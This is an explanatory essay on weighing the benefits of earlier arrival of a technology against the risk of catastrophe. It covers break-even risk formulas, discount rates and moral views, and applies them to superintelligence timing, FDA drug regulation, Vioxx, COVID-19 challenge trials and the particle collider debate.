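# How much catastrophic risk earlier arrival of a beneficial technology can justify

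## The choice between speed and safety, and the terms used to describe it

A new technology can carry both a large benefit and a small chance of disaster, so whoever controls it has to decide how soon to introduce it. If a technology would save a million lives a year, its developers might have to choose between releasing it today, with a small chance of killing everyone on Earth, and releasing it in ten years, after further work has removed that chance. Ten million people it could have saved would die during the wait, but releasing it today would put about eight billion lives at risk. People disagree about how large a chance of disaster a ten-year head start can justify, and about which benefits and harms to count.

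People have argued about versions of this case in several fields. Drug regulators face a mild version when they decide how much testing to require, since some patients die while trials run and others die if a bad drug is approved. Physicists and their critics have argued over whether a particle collider could destroy the planet, and biologists over whether experiments that make viruses spread more easily are worth the risk of an escape. In philosophical work on the long-term future, Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) weighs what is lost by delaying technology against the risk of never reaching its benefits.

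Lately the argument has mostly been about AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when people should launch AI systems far more capable than themselves. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, studies proposals that would cap the danger an AI company may create each month and limit how late any advance may come.

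### Three choices that look alike

In a now-or-never choice, not going ahead means giving up the technology and all its benefits forever. Bostrom's 2026 paper begins with such a choice, between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

The million-lives case differs because the technology arrives either way. From the eleventh year on, it saves a million people a year whether or not it was released early. Early release can add only the benefits of the first ten years, and it carries a danger that waiting would have removed.

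If the danger lies in the first use of the technology and nobody can learn anything about it beforehand, a ten-year delay still results in ten million deaths but doesn't reduce the risk. If the technology then proves catastrophic, the people who lived through the delay will at least have had ten more years of life. Gan includes this possibility in his account of AI by separating the danger of having a system in the world, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the danger of advancing unchanged and adds months of exposure to the systems already in use.

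Bostrom illustrates all three choices with a heart patient considering bypass surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but the untreated disease carries a small risk of death every day. The patient can refuse surgery, have it now, or wait for a more skilful surgeon. If no better surgeon is coming, waiting only adds days on which the heart may fail.

Real cases usually fall between the pure ones, with waiting removing part of the risk at an uncertain pace. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from applying an argument about one choice to a different one. For example, a technology's ability to cure cancer is a reason not to abandon it, but a ten-year delay would lose only ten years of the cure, which may still be a great loss. Anyone who argues for delay on safety grounds needs to explain what will make the technology safer in the meantime.

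### Expected value and what it counts

The usual tool for comparing a gamble with a sure thing is expected value. Multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the chance of killing everyone is 1 in 1,000, the opening case comes out like this (illustrative arithmetic):

- Release now: 1/1,000 × 8 billion deaths = 8 million expected deaths.
- Wait ten years: 1 × 10 million deaths = 10 million expected deaths.

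The figure of eight million deaths is an average over possible futures and isn't the toll in any of them, since the release kills either nobody or everybody. If the chance of killing everybody were 1 in 800, the expected loss would equal the expected gain. The probability at which they are equal is called the break-even risk.

A person can understand the expected value of a bet and still decline it. Bostrom gives the example of a coin flip in which heads doubles someone's remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. The bet is fair in expected years of life, but few people would take it. Economists call this reluctance risk aversion and measure it with a number, γ, which describes how fast extra years (or extra money) lose value as a person has more of them.

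Counting deaths is also rather crude, because a death at 5 takes away much more life than a death at 85. Many analysts therefore count life-years, each of which is one year of one person's life. Suppose, again for illustration, that the million people whom the technology saves each year are mostly old and gain ten years apiece, while the average person alive today has forty years left. The ten-year wait then loses 100 million life-years, and the 1-in-1,000 gamble loses an expected 320 million. The gamble is therefore worse than the wait when measured in life-years, although it looked better when measured in deaths.

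A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a life-year weighted by how good it is to live through. Two years at half of full health make one QALY. The weighting lets an analyst credit a technology for making life better as well as longer, but someone has to assign a number to the improvement in quality.

Governments often want the answer in money, so they use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $5 million. The name misleads people, because the figure only scales up what people pay for very small changes in risk, and nobody in the group has agreed to die for $5 million. Multiplying it by eight billion to put a price on extinction applies it to a case very different from the trade-offs it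 was derived from.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In the opening case, a catastrophe is an event that kills all or nearly all people. Other writers define catastrophe differently, and a probability means little until the reader knows which definition it uses. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count an event as an existential catastrophe if it kills everyone or otherwise sets the world's welfare permanently to about zero. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects a definition that equates the term with human extinction. The term usually also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers and some lasting dystopias, according to the review article *Extinction of the human species*. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, without mentioning deaths.

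US laws define these risks at very different scales. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress reserved "existential risk" for outcomes that would end in human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm civilization, or set it back, on a global scale. California's 2025 statute on large AI developers sets a much lower threshold. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "catastrophic risk" starts at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. A "1% chance of catastrophe" could therefore mean a 1% chance of 51 deaths or of eight billion, depending on the definition.

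### Risks and benefits spread over time

Some dangers arrive all at once and others build up over time. Describing the second kind requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per month or per year that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event is death for a person and catastrophe for the world. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in an earlier paper under the same title, define the hazard rate as the risk of existential catastrophe per period.

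Hazards add up over time, but the probability of catastrophe grows slightly more slowly than their sum. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which totals 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. It is less than 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the months before it. If an individual's hazard of death is constant, their average remaining life is one divided by that hazard. Bostrom uses this relationship in reverse, converting an average of 40 remaining years into a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year.

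Every decision about when to introduce a beneficial technology involves a tradeoff between two kinds of risk. Background risk is the death and danger that people face each year without the technology, while launch risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when it arrives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls these state risk and transition risk, and gives examples beyond AI. New biological capabilities might temporarily raise the danger from disease but permanently reduce it in the long run. A geoengineering project might end the worst risks of climate change, or cause a catastrophe if deployed badly. In both cases, waiting gives people time to find and fix faults, but leaves them exposed for longer to the dangers the technology would reduce.

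Authors make different choices about what to count as background risk. Binder starts with the yearly chance of human extinction. Bostrom (2026) focuses on ordinary mortality, which is about 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Others leave background risk out altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point to a growing body of work on technology and existential risk that assumes stagnation is perfectly safe, and they object that this assumption fails once any risky technology exists.

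A discount rate, written ρ, is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as about 74 today. The rate can combine several reasons for discounting. One is pure time preference, which means caring less about later welfare simply because it is later. Another is the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Bostrom leaves that chance out of his discount rate because his model already includes it as a hazard, and adding it to the rate would count it twice.

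### Whose loss counts

A disaster that killed everyone now alive would also prevent all later generations. Two families of moral views differ greatly on how bad this would be, even given the same facts about the disaster.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. Extinction would be terrible because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. If each had forty years left, the loss would be 320 billion life-years. The generations who would never exist add nothing to this total, because their absence is not a loss for anyone. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse.

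On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, including the welfare of people who would otherwise never exist. The loss from the disaster is then the same 320 billion life-years plus the life-years of everyone who would have lived later. As an illustration, if humanity would have continued for a thousand more generations of eight billion people, each living 75 years, those generations would have had 600 trillion life-years, nearly two thousand times the loss to people now alive. Bostrom (2026) calls a standpoint that extends concern to all possible future generations "impersonal".

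In practice, a person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who are alive now, even though other people will certainly exist later if things go well. Bostrom explains why in a footnote to the 2003 paper. Almost any decision large enough to shape the future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so different sperm fertilize different eggs. Two policies on a new technology would therefore lead, after a while, to two separate sets of people. Nobody in the later population is better or worse off than they would have been under the other policy, because they would not have existed.

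An author can base a calculation on one of these views without holding it. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter, apparently Bostrom, concedes that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

The two views also differ on what a delay is. Someone who dies in the third year of a ten-year wait never gets the technology. On a person-affecting view, the choice for ten million people in the opening case was therefore between now and never, rather than between now and later. On the total view those deaths count as well, but so do all the people born afterwards, who will have the technology from birth whichever date the developers choose, as long as there is no catastrophe.

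## Getting a benefit sooner compared with getting it at all

The main objection to gambling for speed builds on the difference between losing ten years of a technology and losing all of it. It has four steps:

1. The technology will arrive whether or not anyone takes the risk, and by the later date its developers will have made it safe.
2. Taking the risk therefore gains only the years in between, Δ.
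3. A catastrophe ends the technology's benefits for good, along with everything else people have.
4. The gain to weigh against the risk is therefore the value of those Δ years, and not the whole worth of the technology.

Yudkowsky objects in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false dichotomy, because people could also take the time to do the job properly. He and Nate Soares wrote the page to accompany a book in which they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. Both would still consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

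*The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, relies mainly on the third step. Its author accepts that delay costs lives, and thinks faster AI may give the author's grandparents, who are in their nineties, their best chance of living more than a few more years. The author still favours slowing down, because nobody could recover from the catastrophe. The first step is false for those grandparents and for anyone else who would die during the wait. The objection is strongest when applied to the world's welfare as a whole, over a period much longer than one life.

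### The break-even risk

A simple model shows how much risk a given number of years can justify. The model and its figures are illustrative arithmetic, not any author's estimates. Suppose the world yields welfare worth a per year now, and a + b per year once the technology is here. With a discount rate of ρ, one unit of welfare a year forever is worth 1/ρ today. A catastrophe reduces welfare to zero for good. The two options are then worth:

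- Go now, with risk p: (1 − p)(a + b)/ρ
- Wait Δ years for a safe version: [a + b·e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>]/ρ

People who wait have a throughout, but b starts only after Δ years, so discounting shrinks its value by the factor e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>. Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives:

break-even risk = (1 − e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>) × b/(a + b)

The fraction b/(a + b) is the technology's share of the welfare that a catastrophe would destroy. The term in brackets is the share of the technology's present value that falls within its first Δ years. In a now-or-never choice, refusing the risk leaves people with only a/ρ. The term in brackets then becomes 1, so the break-even risk is b/(a + b).

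If the technology would double the world's welfare, so that b = a, the break-even risks are:

| Years gained | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 7% | 3.6% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 13% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 26% | 2.4% |
| Now or never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At a 3% discount rate, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should go ahead if the choice is now or never, but should wait if a safe version would be available in ten years. The false-dichotomy objection changes the decision for any risk between 13% and 50%. Below 13%, they should go ahead in both cases, and above 50%, in neither. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain if developers rush, so on these numbers he would refuse even a now-or-never gamble. The objection matters more to people who think the danger is real but moderate.

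At a discount rate of 0.1%, the objection changes the decision for every risk between 0.5% and 50%. The tolerable risk therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. With no discounting and a vast future, it becomes very small. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If the choice is between getting a technology now and never getting it, a good enough technology can justify almost any risk. When b is nine times a, for example, the break-even risk is 90%. But if the choice is between getting the same technology now and getting it in ten years, the break-even risk is only 23% at a 3% discount rate, and it stays below 26% however large b becomes. A better technology increases the loss from each year of delay, but it also increases the loss from a catastrophe, which would destroy the better future too. The same ceiling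 applies if the benefits keep growing after the technology arrives, as long as they would grow in the same way from a later start.

The difference between getting a benefit sooner and getting it at all is partly one of degree. *The costs of caution* supposes that people might cure cancer in 2200 without advanced AI. A reply beneath the essay puts the date with advanced AI at 2040, which is 160 years sooner. At a 3% discount rate, getting a benefit 160 years sooner is worth almost as much as getting it rather than never having it, and the break-even risk for a technology that doubles welfare is just under 50%. At a 0.1% discount rate, the break-even risk is about 7%. But the 160-year gain comes from comparing a world with advanced AI to one that gives it up, and postponing AI by ten years would delay the cure by only about ten years.

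Some of the benefits may also arrive by other routes during the wait. Yudkowsky points to ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools that speed it up, and preserving the brains of the dead until medicine can revive them. If such routes supplied half of b from the start of the wait, the break-even risk for ten years at 3% would fall from 13% to 6.5%. He doesn't estimate how much they would deliver, though, and brain preservation helps only if someone later finds a way to reverse it. *The costs of caution* predicts that advanced AI will do the work of hundreds of millions of excellent biomedical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands there are now. If that is right, the other routes would probably supply much less than half of the benefit within ten years.

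### An early version, about a particle collider

The same disagreement came up in 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider began operating at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Critics feared that its collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, answers them with an argument adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord. If running the collider has a probability p of killing everyone and otherwise makes human lives X times better on average, then running it has a higher expected value than not running it when X is greater than 1/(1 − p). For a risk of one in a billion, the collider has to improve lives by only about one part in a billion. According to the post, earlier spin-offs from physics, including the World Wide Web, had probably done more than that for a large part of humanity.

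This is the now-or-never formula in different notation, with X equal to (a + b)/a. In a reply to a reader, the author pointed out that the number of people cancels out of the inequality, so counting everyone who will ever live gives the same result as counting only those alive today. That holds if the benefits also reach future people.

One reader accepted the argument for a choice between running the collider and never running it, but found it much harder to see how hurrying could help people in the far future if the alternative was to run it after more thought about the risks. Another wrote that "a decade or five" of study would keep almost all the benefits at lower risk. The model above supports their point. The discount rate cancels out in a now-or-never choice, so the length of the future makes no difference, but it stays in the formula when the choice is between now and later. If ten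 years of study would have made the collider certainly safe, the improvement needed to justify running it at once rises from one part in a billion to about four parts at a 3% discount rate, and to about a hundred parts at 0.1%. The spin-offs therefore have to be worth more than the post requires, and only those that come from starting ten years earlier count. Even a hundred parts in a billion is a small improvement, though, so the objection doesn't settle the collider case.

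Another reader rejected the whole method. He wrote that the same rule would make a 50% chance of destroying everything acceptable in return for more than doubling all the good in the world, and he thought no doubling could justify that risk. The bottom row of the table describes this bet, so anyone who shares his reaction has reason to consider the table's figures too permissive.

### If waiting does not make the technology safer

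The objection depends on developers using the extra years to remove the danger. If the launch risk instead stays the same, the break-even risk returns to b/(a + b), however long the delay. Launching now is then better than waiting if the risk is below that figure, and people should never launch the technology if the risk is above it.

In the tables in Bostrom's 2026 paper, if safety makes no progress, the best policy under his model is either to launch as soon as possible or never to launch. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, the best policy is to launch at a risk of 20% and never to launch at a risk of 50%.

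Usually, though, waiting would remove some of the risk. If it removes a fraction f, the break-even risk is the earlier figure, (1 − e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>) × b/(a + b), divided by 1 − (1 − f)e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>. For a ten-year wait and a technology that doubles welfare, this gives:

| Share of the launch risk removed by waiting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth | 39% | 31% | 4.6% |
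| Half | 21% | 12% | 1.0% |
| Nine tenths | 14% | 7.6% | 0.55% |
| All | 13% | 7% | 0.5% |

A delay that removes only a tenth of the danger does little to strengthen the objection at a 3% discount rate, but at 0.1% it lowers the tolerable risk from 50% to under 5%. People who give the distant future nearly full weight can therefore favour delay even if they expect it to reduce the danger only slightly. To persuade them otherwise, an advocate of speed would have to argue that the extra years would remove almost none of the danger.

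Waiting can also help without making the technology safer. Bostrom distinguishes work that improves an AI system from work that shows how dangerous the system is. Suppose ten years of testing would reveal for certain whether a technology is catastrophic but could not repair it. People could then abandon a dangerous one and keep the world they have. With b = a, the break-even risk is 21% at a 3% discount rate, the same as if the wait had halved the danger, because abandoning the dangerous technology saves a, half of the a + b that a successful repair would have saved.

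Some dangers are hard to study in advance. *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics* observes that with physics disasters, the actions needed to learn the risk add to it. Calculation can't settle the matter, because the theories it relies on may be wrong. Indirect evidence can still help. The post describes how Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used how late in the universe's history the Earth formed to estimate that all causes combined sterilize fewer than one planet in a billion each year.

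The value of delaying AI depends largely on when the delay happens. Bostrom expects a pause to achieve most once developers have the finished system but have not yet released it, because before then researchers can study only its precursors. He also describes how a delay could increase the risk. If a ban stops the training of new systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the ban ends, and the world would have had no practice in living with weaker systems. If the launch risk is below b/(a + b) today, a delay that raises it also loses years of benefit.

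### If the delay becomes permanent

The objection also assumes that the technology will eventually arrive. A temporary halt might never end, which would mean losing the whole benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a ten-year delay becomes permanent, with the world continuing at value a per year forever. Waiting is then worth [a + 0.95·b·e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>]/ρ, and the break-even risk is (1 − 0.95·e<sup>−ρΔ</sup>) × b/(a + b). At a 3% discount rate, e<sup>−ρΔ</sup> is 0.741, so with b = a the break-even risk is (1 − 0.704)/2, or about 15%, compared with 13% when the technology was sure to arrive.

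The difference is larger for people who discount less, because someone who cares about the distant future loses little from a ten-year delay compared with never getting the technology. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the break-even risk rises from 7% to 9%, and at 0.1% it rises from 0.5% to 3%. Never getting the technology is still less bad than a catastrophe, which takes away a as well as b. If b = a, a 5% chance of permanent abandonment is about as bad as a 2.5% chance of catastrophe.

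Bostrom lists this outcome among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong, calling it a "de facto permaban", and suggests how it might happen without anyone intending it. People often care far more about immediate costs than about slightly later ones, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the planned launch date arrives, those in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and they may do the same at the next date. Even if each person's preferences were consistent over time, the delay could continue if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, because each new group might have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

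The 5% in this calculation is only an illustration, and Bostrom gives no probability of his own. A later generation might also lift a ban that seems permanent, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. If people lifted the ban after fifty years, the loss would be fifty years of benefit, and avoiding that loss would justify a risk of only 2.4% at a 0.1% discount rate. To show that the whole benefit is at stake, an advocate of speed needs a reason to think no later generation would lift the ban.

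One such reason is that another catastrophe might leave no later generation. Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year and the technology would end it. At a 0.1% discount rate, the break-even risk for a ten-year wait then rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%.

### If others build the technology anyway

The calculations so far treat the world as a single decision-maker. But a company or government can delay only its own launch, and its rivals may use the time to catch up. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which AI developer is ahead, and estimates any lead at a few months. He also warns that a pause may move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries.

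Suppose a rival will launch in six months with a 10% risk of catastrophe, whatever the leading developer does. If the leader doesn't launch, the world goes six months without the technology and then faces the rival's 10% risk. At a 3% discount rate and with b = a, launching now breaks even for the leader at a risk of 10.6%. So if the leader's own system carries a 9% risk, launching it now is better for the world than leaving the launch to the rival.

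A leader has a better option if it can use the six months to make its own system safer and still launch before the rival. If its system carries a 10% risk today, waiting is worthwhile as long as the work brings the risk below 9.4%. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a few months may not be long enough to fix a serious fault.

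One developer can be justified in going ahead because others will build the technology anyway, even if the race as a whole is not justified. Suppose two developers care only about the world's welfare, each has a system that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the discount rate is 1.5%. The world would be better off if both waited ten years for a safe version, since gaining ten years justifies only a 7% risk. But if either expects the other to launch within six months, going first is justified at any risk up to 10.3%, so it should launch. Each would prefer to wait if it could rely on the other to do so, so an agreement both could check would remove the reason to race. Developers who also want the profit or power of being first would still be tempted to cheat.

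Bostrom sketches a limited agreement of this kind. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres were idle. A strict worldwide ban would do more to stop rivals from exploiting anyone's restraint, but he thinks it would also be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

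## Counting the lives saved by earlier arrival

Nobody can directly observe the quantities a and b in the break-even formula, but governments do record deaths. Analysts who want a firmer estimate of what earlier arrival is worth can start by counting the people who would otherwise die waiting:

lives saved = deaths per year from the causes the technology treats × share of those deaths it would prevent × years gained

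Suppose a disease kills two million people a year, and a treatment that would prevent 30% of those deaths arrives eighteen months sooner. The earlier arrival saves 900,000 lives. (The figures here and in other examples without a named source are illustrative.) Using the disease's whole death toll would overstate the gain, because a treatment that works in 60% of patients and reaches half of them prevents only 30% of the deaths.

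Starting a slow rollout a year earlier can save as many lives as a year of full use. Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year at full use, but takes ten years to reach everyone at a steady pace. If it starts a year sooner, its coverage is ten percentage points higher in most years of the rollout, which saves about 100,000 extra people a year for about ten years. That adds up to a million people, although most of them benefit years after the launch.

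The number of lives saved by earlier arrival depends on how much sooner people get the technology on average. If a product goes on sale now and takes five years to reach everyone, people wait two and a half years on average. If its makers instead spend a year building more factories before launch, and the product then takes three years to reach everyone, the average wait is the same, so the earlier launch gains nothing. The gain also shrinks if the deaths would have stopped anyway, for example because an epidemic ends before most people get the vaccine.

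### What a stricter drug law cost

Economists have tried for half a century to measure the harm done by caution in drug regulation. Until 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 180 days to block a new drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe. Congress then also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, removed the time limit, and gave the agency control over tests on patients. The law began with Senator Kefauver's complaint that companies were charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. It probably passed because the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the old rules.

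Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new active chemical fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug law, he fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs companies had already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

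Fifteen yearly observations are weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, and a comparison with Britain suggests a somewhat smaller effect. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The ratio fell to 46% of its earlier level, while Peltzman's model implies that US introductions fell to 34% of what they would have been without the law. He argues that the British comparison understates the damage because most new drugs in Britain came from companies that also sold a lot in the United States, and the cost of meeting the American law could stop them from developing a drug for either country.

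Losing new drugs might not matter if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman tested whether companies had been fooling doctors before 1962. If they had, demand for new drugs should have dropped once doctors had some experience with them, but the drugs from 1960–62 had kept their market share four years after their introduction. He also looked at hospital purchases, state lists of reimbursable drugs and the American Medical Association's reviews, and found no convincing evidence that the law had screened out bad drugs in particular. He concluded that its net effect on consumers was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion a year they spent on drugs.

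Peltzman measured the loss by what buyers were willing to pay, so his figure isn't a count of deaths. Much of the loss comes from drugs that never reached the market rather than from drugs that arrived late. He left drug safety to a companion study. Reason magazine praised that study and expected the FDA to reject its premises, including the idea that consumers are the right judges of whether a drug works. Policy specialists gave this kind of research an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website.

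### Faster reviews and one bad drug

In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines for reviewing their applications. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of the faster reviews. They estimated that patients and companies together gained $14–31 billion, which they converted to 140,000–310,000 life-years. They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. They consider this loss an extreme upper bound, because they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

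On these figures, speed did at least two and a half times as much good as harm. But the life-years gained are dollar gains converted at $100,000 per life-year, the ratio at both ends of the range, rather than a count of patients who survived. Of those dollar gains, $7–11 billion went to drug producers. If only the $7–20 billion that went to consumers counts, the gain is 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the 56,000 counted as harm.

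The harm may have been much larger. The 56,000 figure relies on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and the agency warns against using those reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm. The reports include 1,349 deaths attributed to Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004. Researchers who compared Californian patients on Vioxx with others on similar painkillers estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the United States. If 44% of those were fatal, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the loss from Vioxx alone was between 630,000 and a million life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of the total gain from faster reviews.

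An FDA official dismissed the estimate of these deaths as the product of a model built on a string of assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If not, the deaths can't be attributed to faster reviews. Even so, whether years of faster approvals did more good than harm can depend on how someone counts the victims of a single drug, and a regulator can approve dozens of good drugs without learning how much harm the worst one will do.

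### How much proof to require

Part of the delay in approving a drug comes from the amount of evidence regulators require. Regulators can make two kinds of error: approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. Trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of the first error and about a 20% chance of the second, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these conventions came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a good batch of factory products does far less harm than rejecting a drug that could have kept dying patients alive.

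One proposal is to set the standard of proof for approving a drug separately for each disease. The method uses US data on the burden of the disease to estimate the harm to health from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one, and starts from a prior probability that the drug works. It then finds the trial size and standard of proof that minimize total expected harm, both to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial and to everyone the decision affects afterwards. A disease with more patients therefore calls for a larger trial, because the decision affects more people.

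*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, published 2019) reports that the optimal standard for approving drugs varies widely by disease. For pancreatic cancer, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug is 23.9–27.8%, about ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer it is 1.2–1.5%, which makes the conventional level too lenient. In the earlier 2015 version, the optimal levels were 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease.

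The results differ because some patients have more to lose than others. Only about 1% of people with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer survive for five years, so they lose little by trying a drug that turns out to be useless and a lot by going without one that works. The percentages depend on how much harm an analyst assigns to each kind of error, and patients, regulators and shareholders would assign different amounts. The method can also be run in reverse to calculate what harms a regulator must have in mind if 2.5% is the right standard.

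This supports part of Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and operating on a heart patient, since a worse outlook without treatment justifies a riskier treatment. By the same reasoning, approval should require stronger evidence when a wrong approval would do more harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that an ineffective drug has side effects, but these harm only patients with one disease, which is far less harm than the death of everyone on Earth.

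### What a few months were worth in the COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020, forecasters expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed shortening the wait by deliberately infecting volunteers. In a conventional final-stage trial, researchers vaccinate several thousand people and wait to see how many catch the disease, which can take many months if few people nearby are infected. Researchers had to abandon Ebola vaccine trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone because there were too few patients left, according to the news site Quartz.

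In the proposed trial, about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 would receive either a vaccine or a placebo and then be exposed to the virus in isolation. If the vaccine worked, researchers would give it to at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly and the sick, to check its short-term safety. Quartz reported an estimate that challenge trials would be at least four months faster than standard ones.

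Eyal and colleagues thought getting a vaccine sooner could save thousands of lives, or conceivably millions. They cited a model that forecast 20 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020, even with measures to slow the spread. At that rate, about 6.7 million people would die in four months. If the vaccine was effective enough and rolled out fast enough to prevent a quarter of those deaths, having it four months sooner would save about 1.7 million lives. The forecast dates from the first weeks of the pandemic, and with a tenth as many deaths, the gain would be about 170,000 lives.

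The danger to the volunteers is tiny by comparison. If each of the 100 had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1. The increase in risk could be smaller than that, because the researchers would recruit people who were likely to catch the virus anyway and would guarantee them good medical care. The volunteers would also have agreed to the risk.

A larger danger is that a quicker trial could miss a fault in a vaccine that millions of people then receive. A vaccine that protects young volunteers might not protect the wider population, and some earlier vaccines against related viruses had made the disease worse in animals. Eyal and colleagues proposed infecting small groups one after another, so that researchers could stop at the first strong sign that the vaccine was making the disease worse. They also proposed continuing to monitor people after the vaccine's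 release.

Conventional trials were faster than expected, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines in December 2020. Challenge trials could therefore have saved less time. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later reassessment of the costs of FDA regulation, credits accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 with "unprecedented net benefits", for the wider economy as well as for health.

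### Converting lives into a risk of catastrophe

Dividing the lives saved by the number of people a catastrophe would kill gives the risk of catastrophe that earlier arrival can justify. If introducing a technology a year sooner saves a million people, and the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people in the world, that risk is 1 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1.2 in 10,000.

The break-even risk is lower if the people saved are older than average. Suppose each of them gains 20 years, while a catastrophe would cost the average person 40. The gain is then 20 million life-years against a possible loss of 328 billion, so the break-even risk is about 6 in 100,000. The table applies both methods to larger and smaller gains.

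| Lives saved by arriving a year sooner | Break-even risk, counting deaths | Break-even risk, counting life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 164,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 16,400 |
| 10 million | 1 in 820 | 1 in 1,640 |
| 62 million (all deaths) | about 1 in 130 | about 1 in 260 |

The medical gains look small on this scale. The highest estimate for faster FDA reviews, 310,000 life-years, would offset about a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Saving 1.7 million people with an earlier COVID-19 vaccine would offset a risk of about 2 in 10,000. That figure is lower when measured in life-years, because the disease was most dangerous to old people.

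The bottom row of the table shows the most that any technology could achieve in a year by preventing deaths. The 62 million people who die each year are 0.76% of the world's population. Someone who counts only deaths can therefore accept a risk of at most about 0.76% for each year gained, or 7.6% for ten years, if the death rate and population stay the same. To accept more, they would also have to count other benefits, such as better lives, protection from other catastrophes, or the very long lifespans that Bostrom expects from superintelligence.

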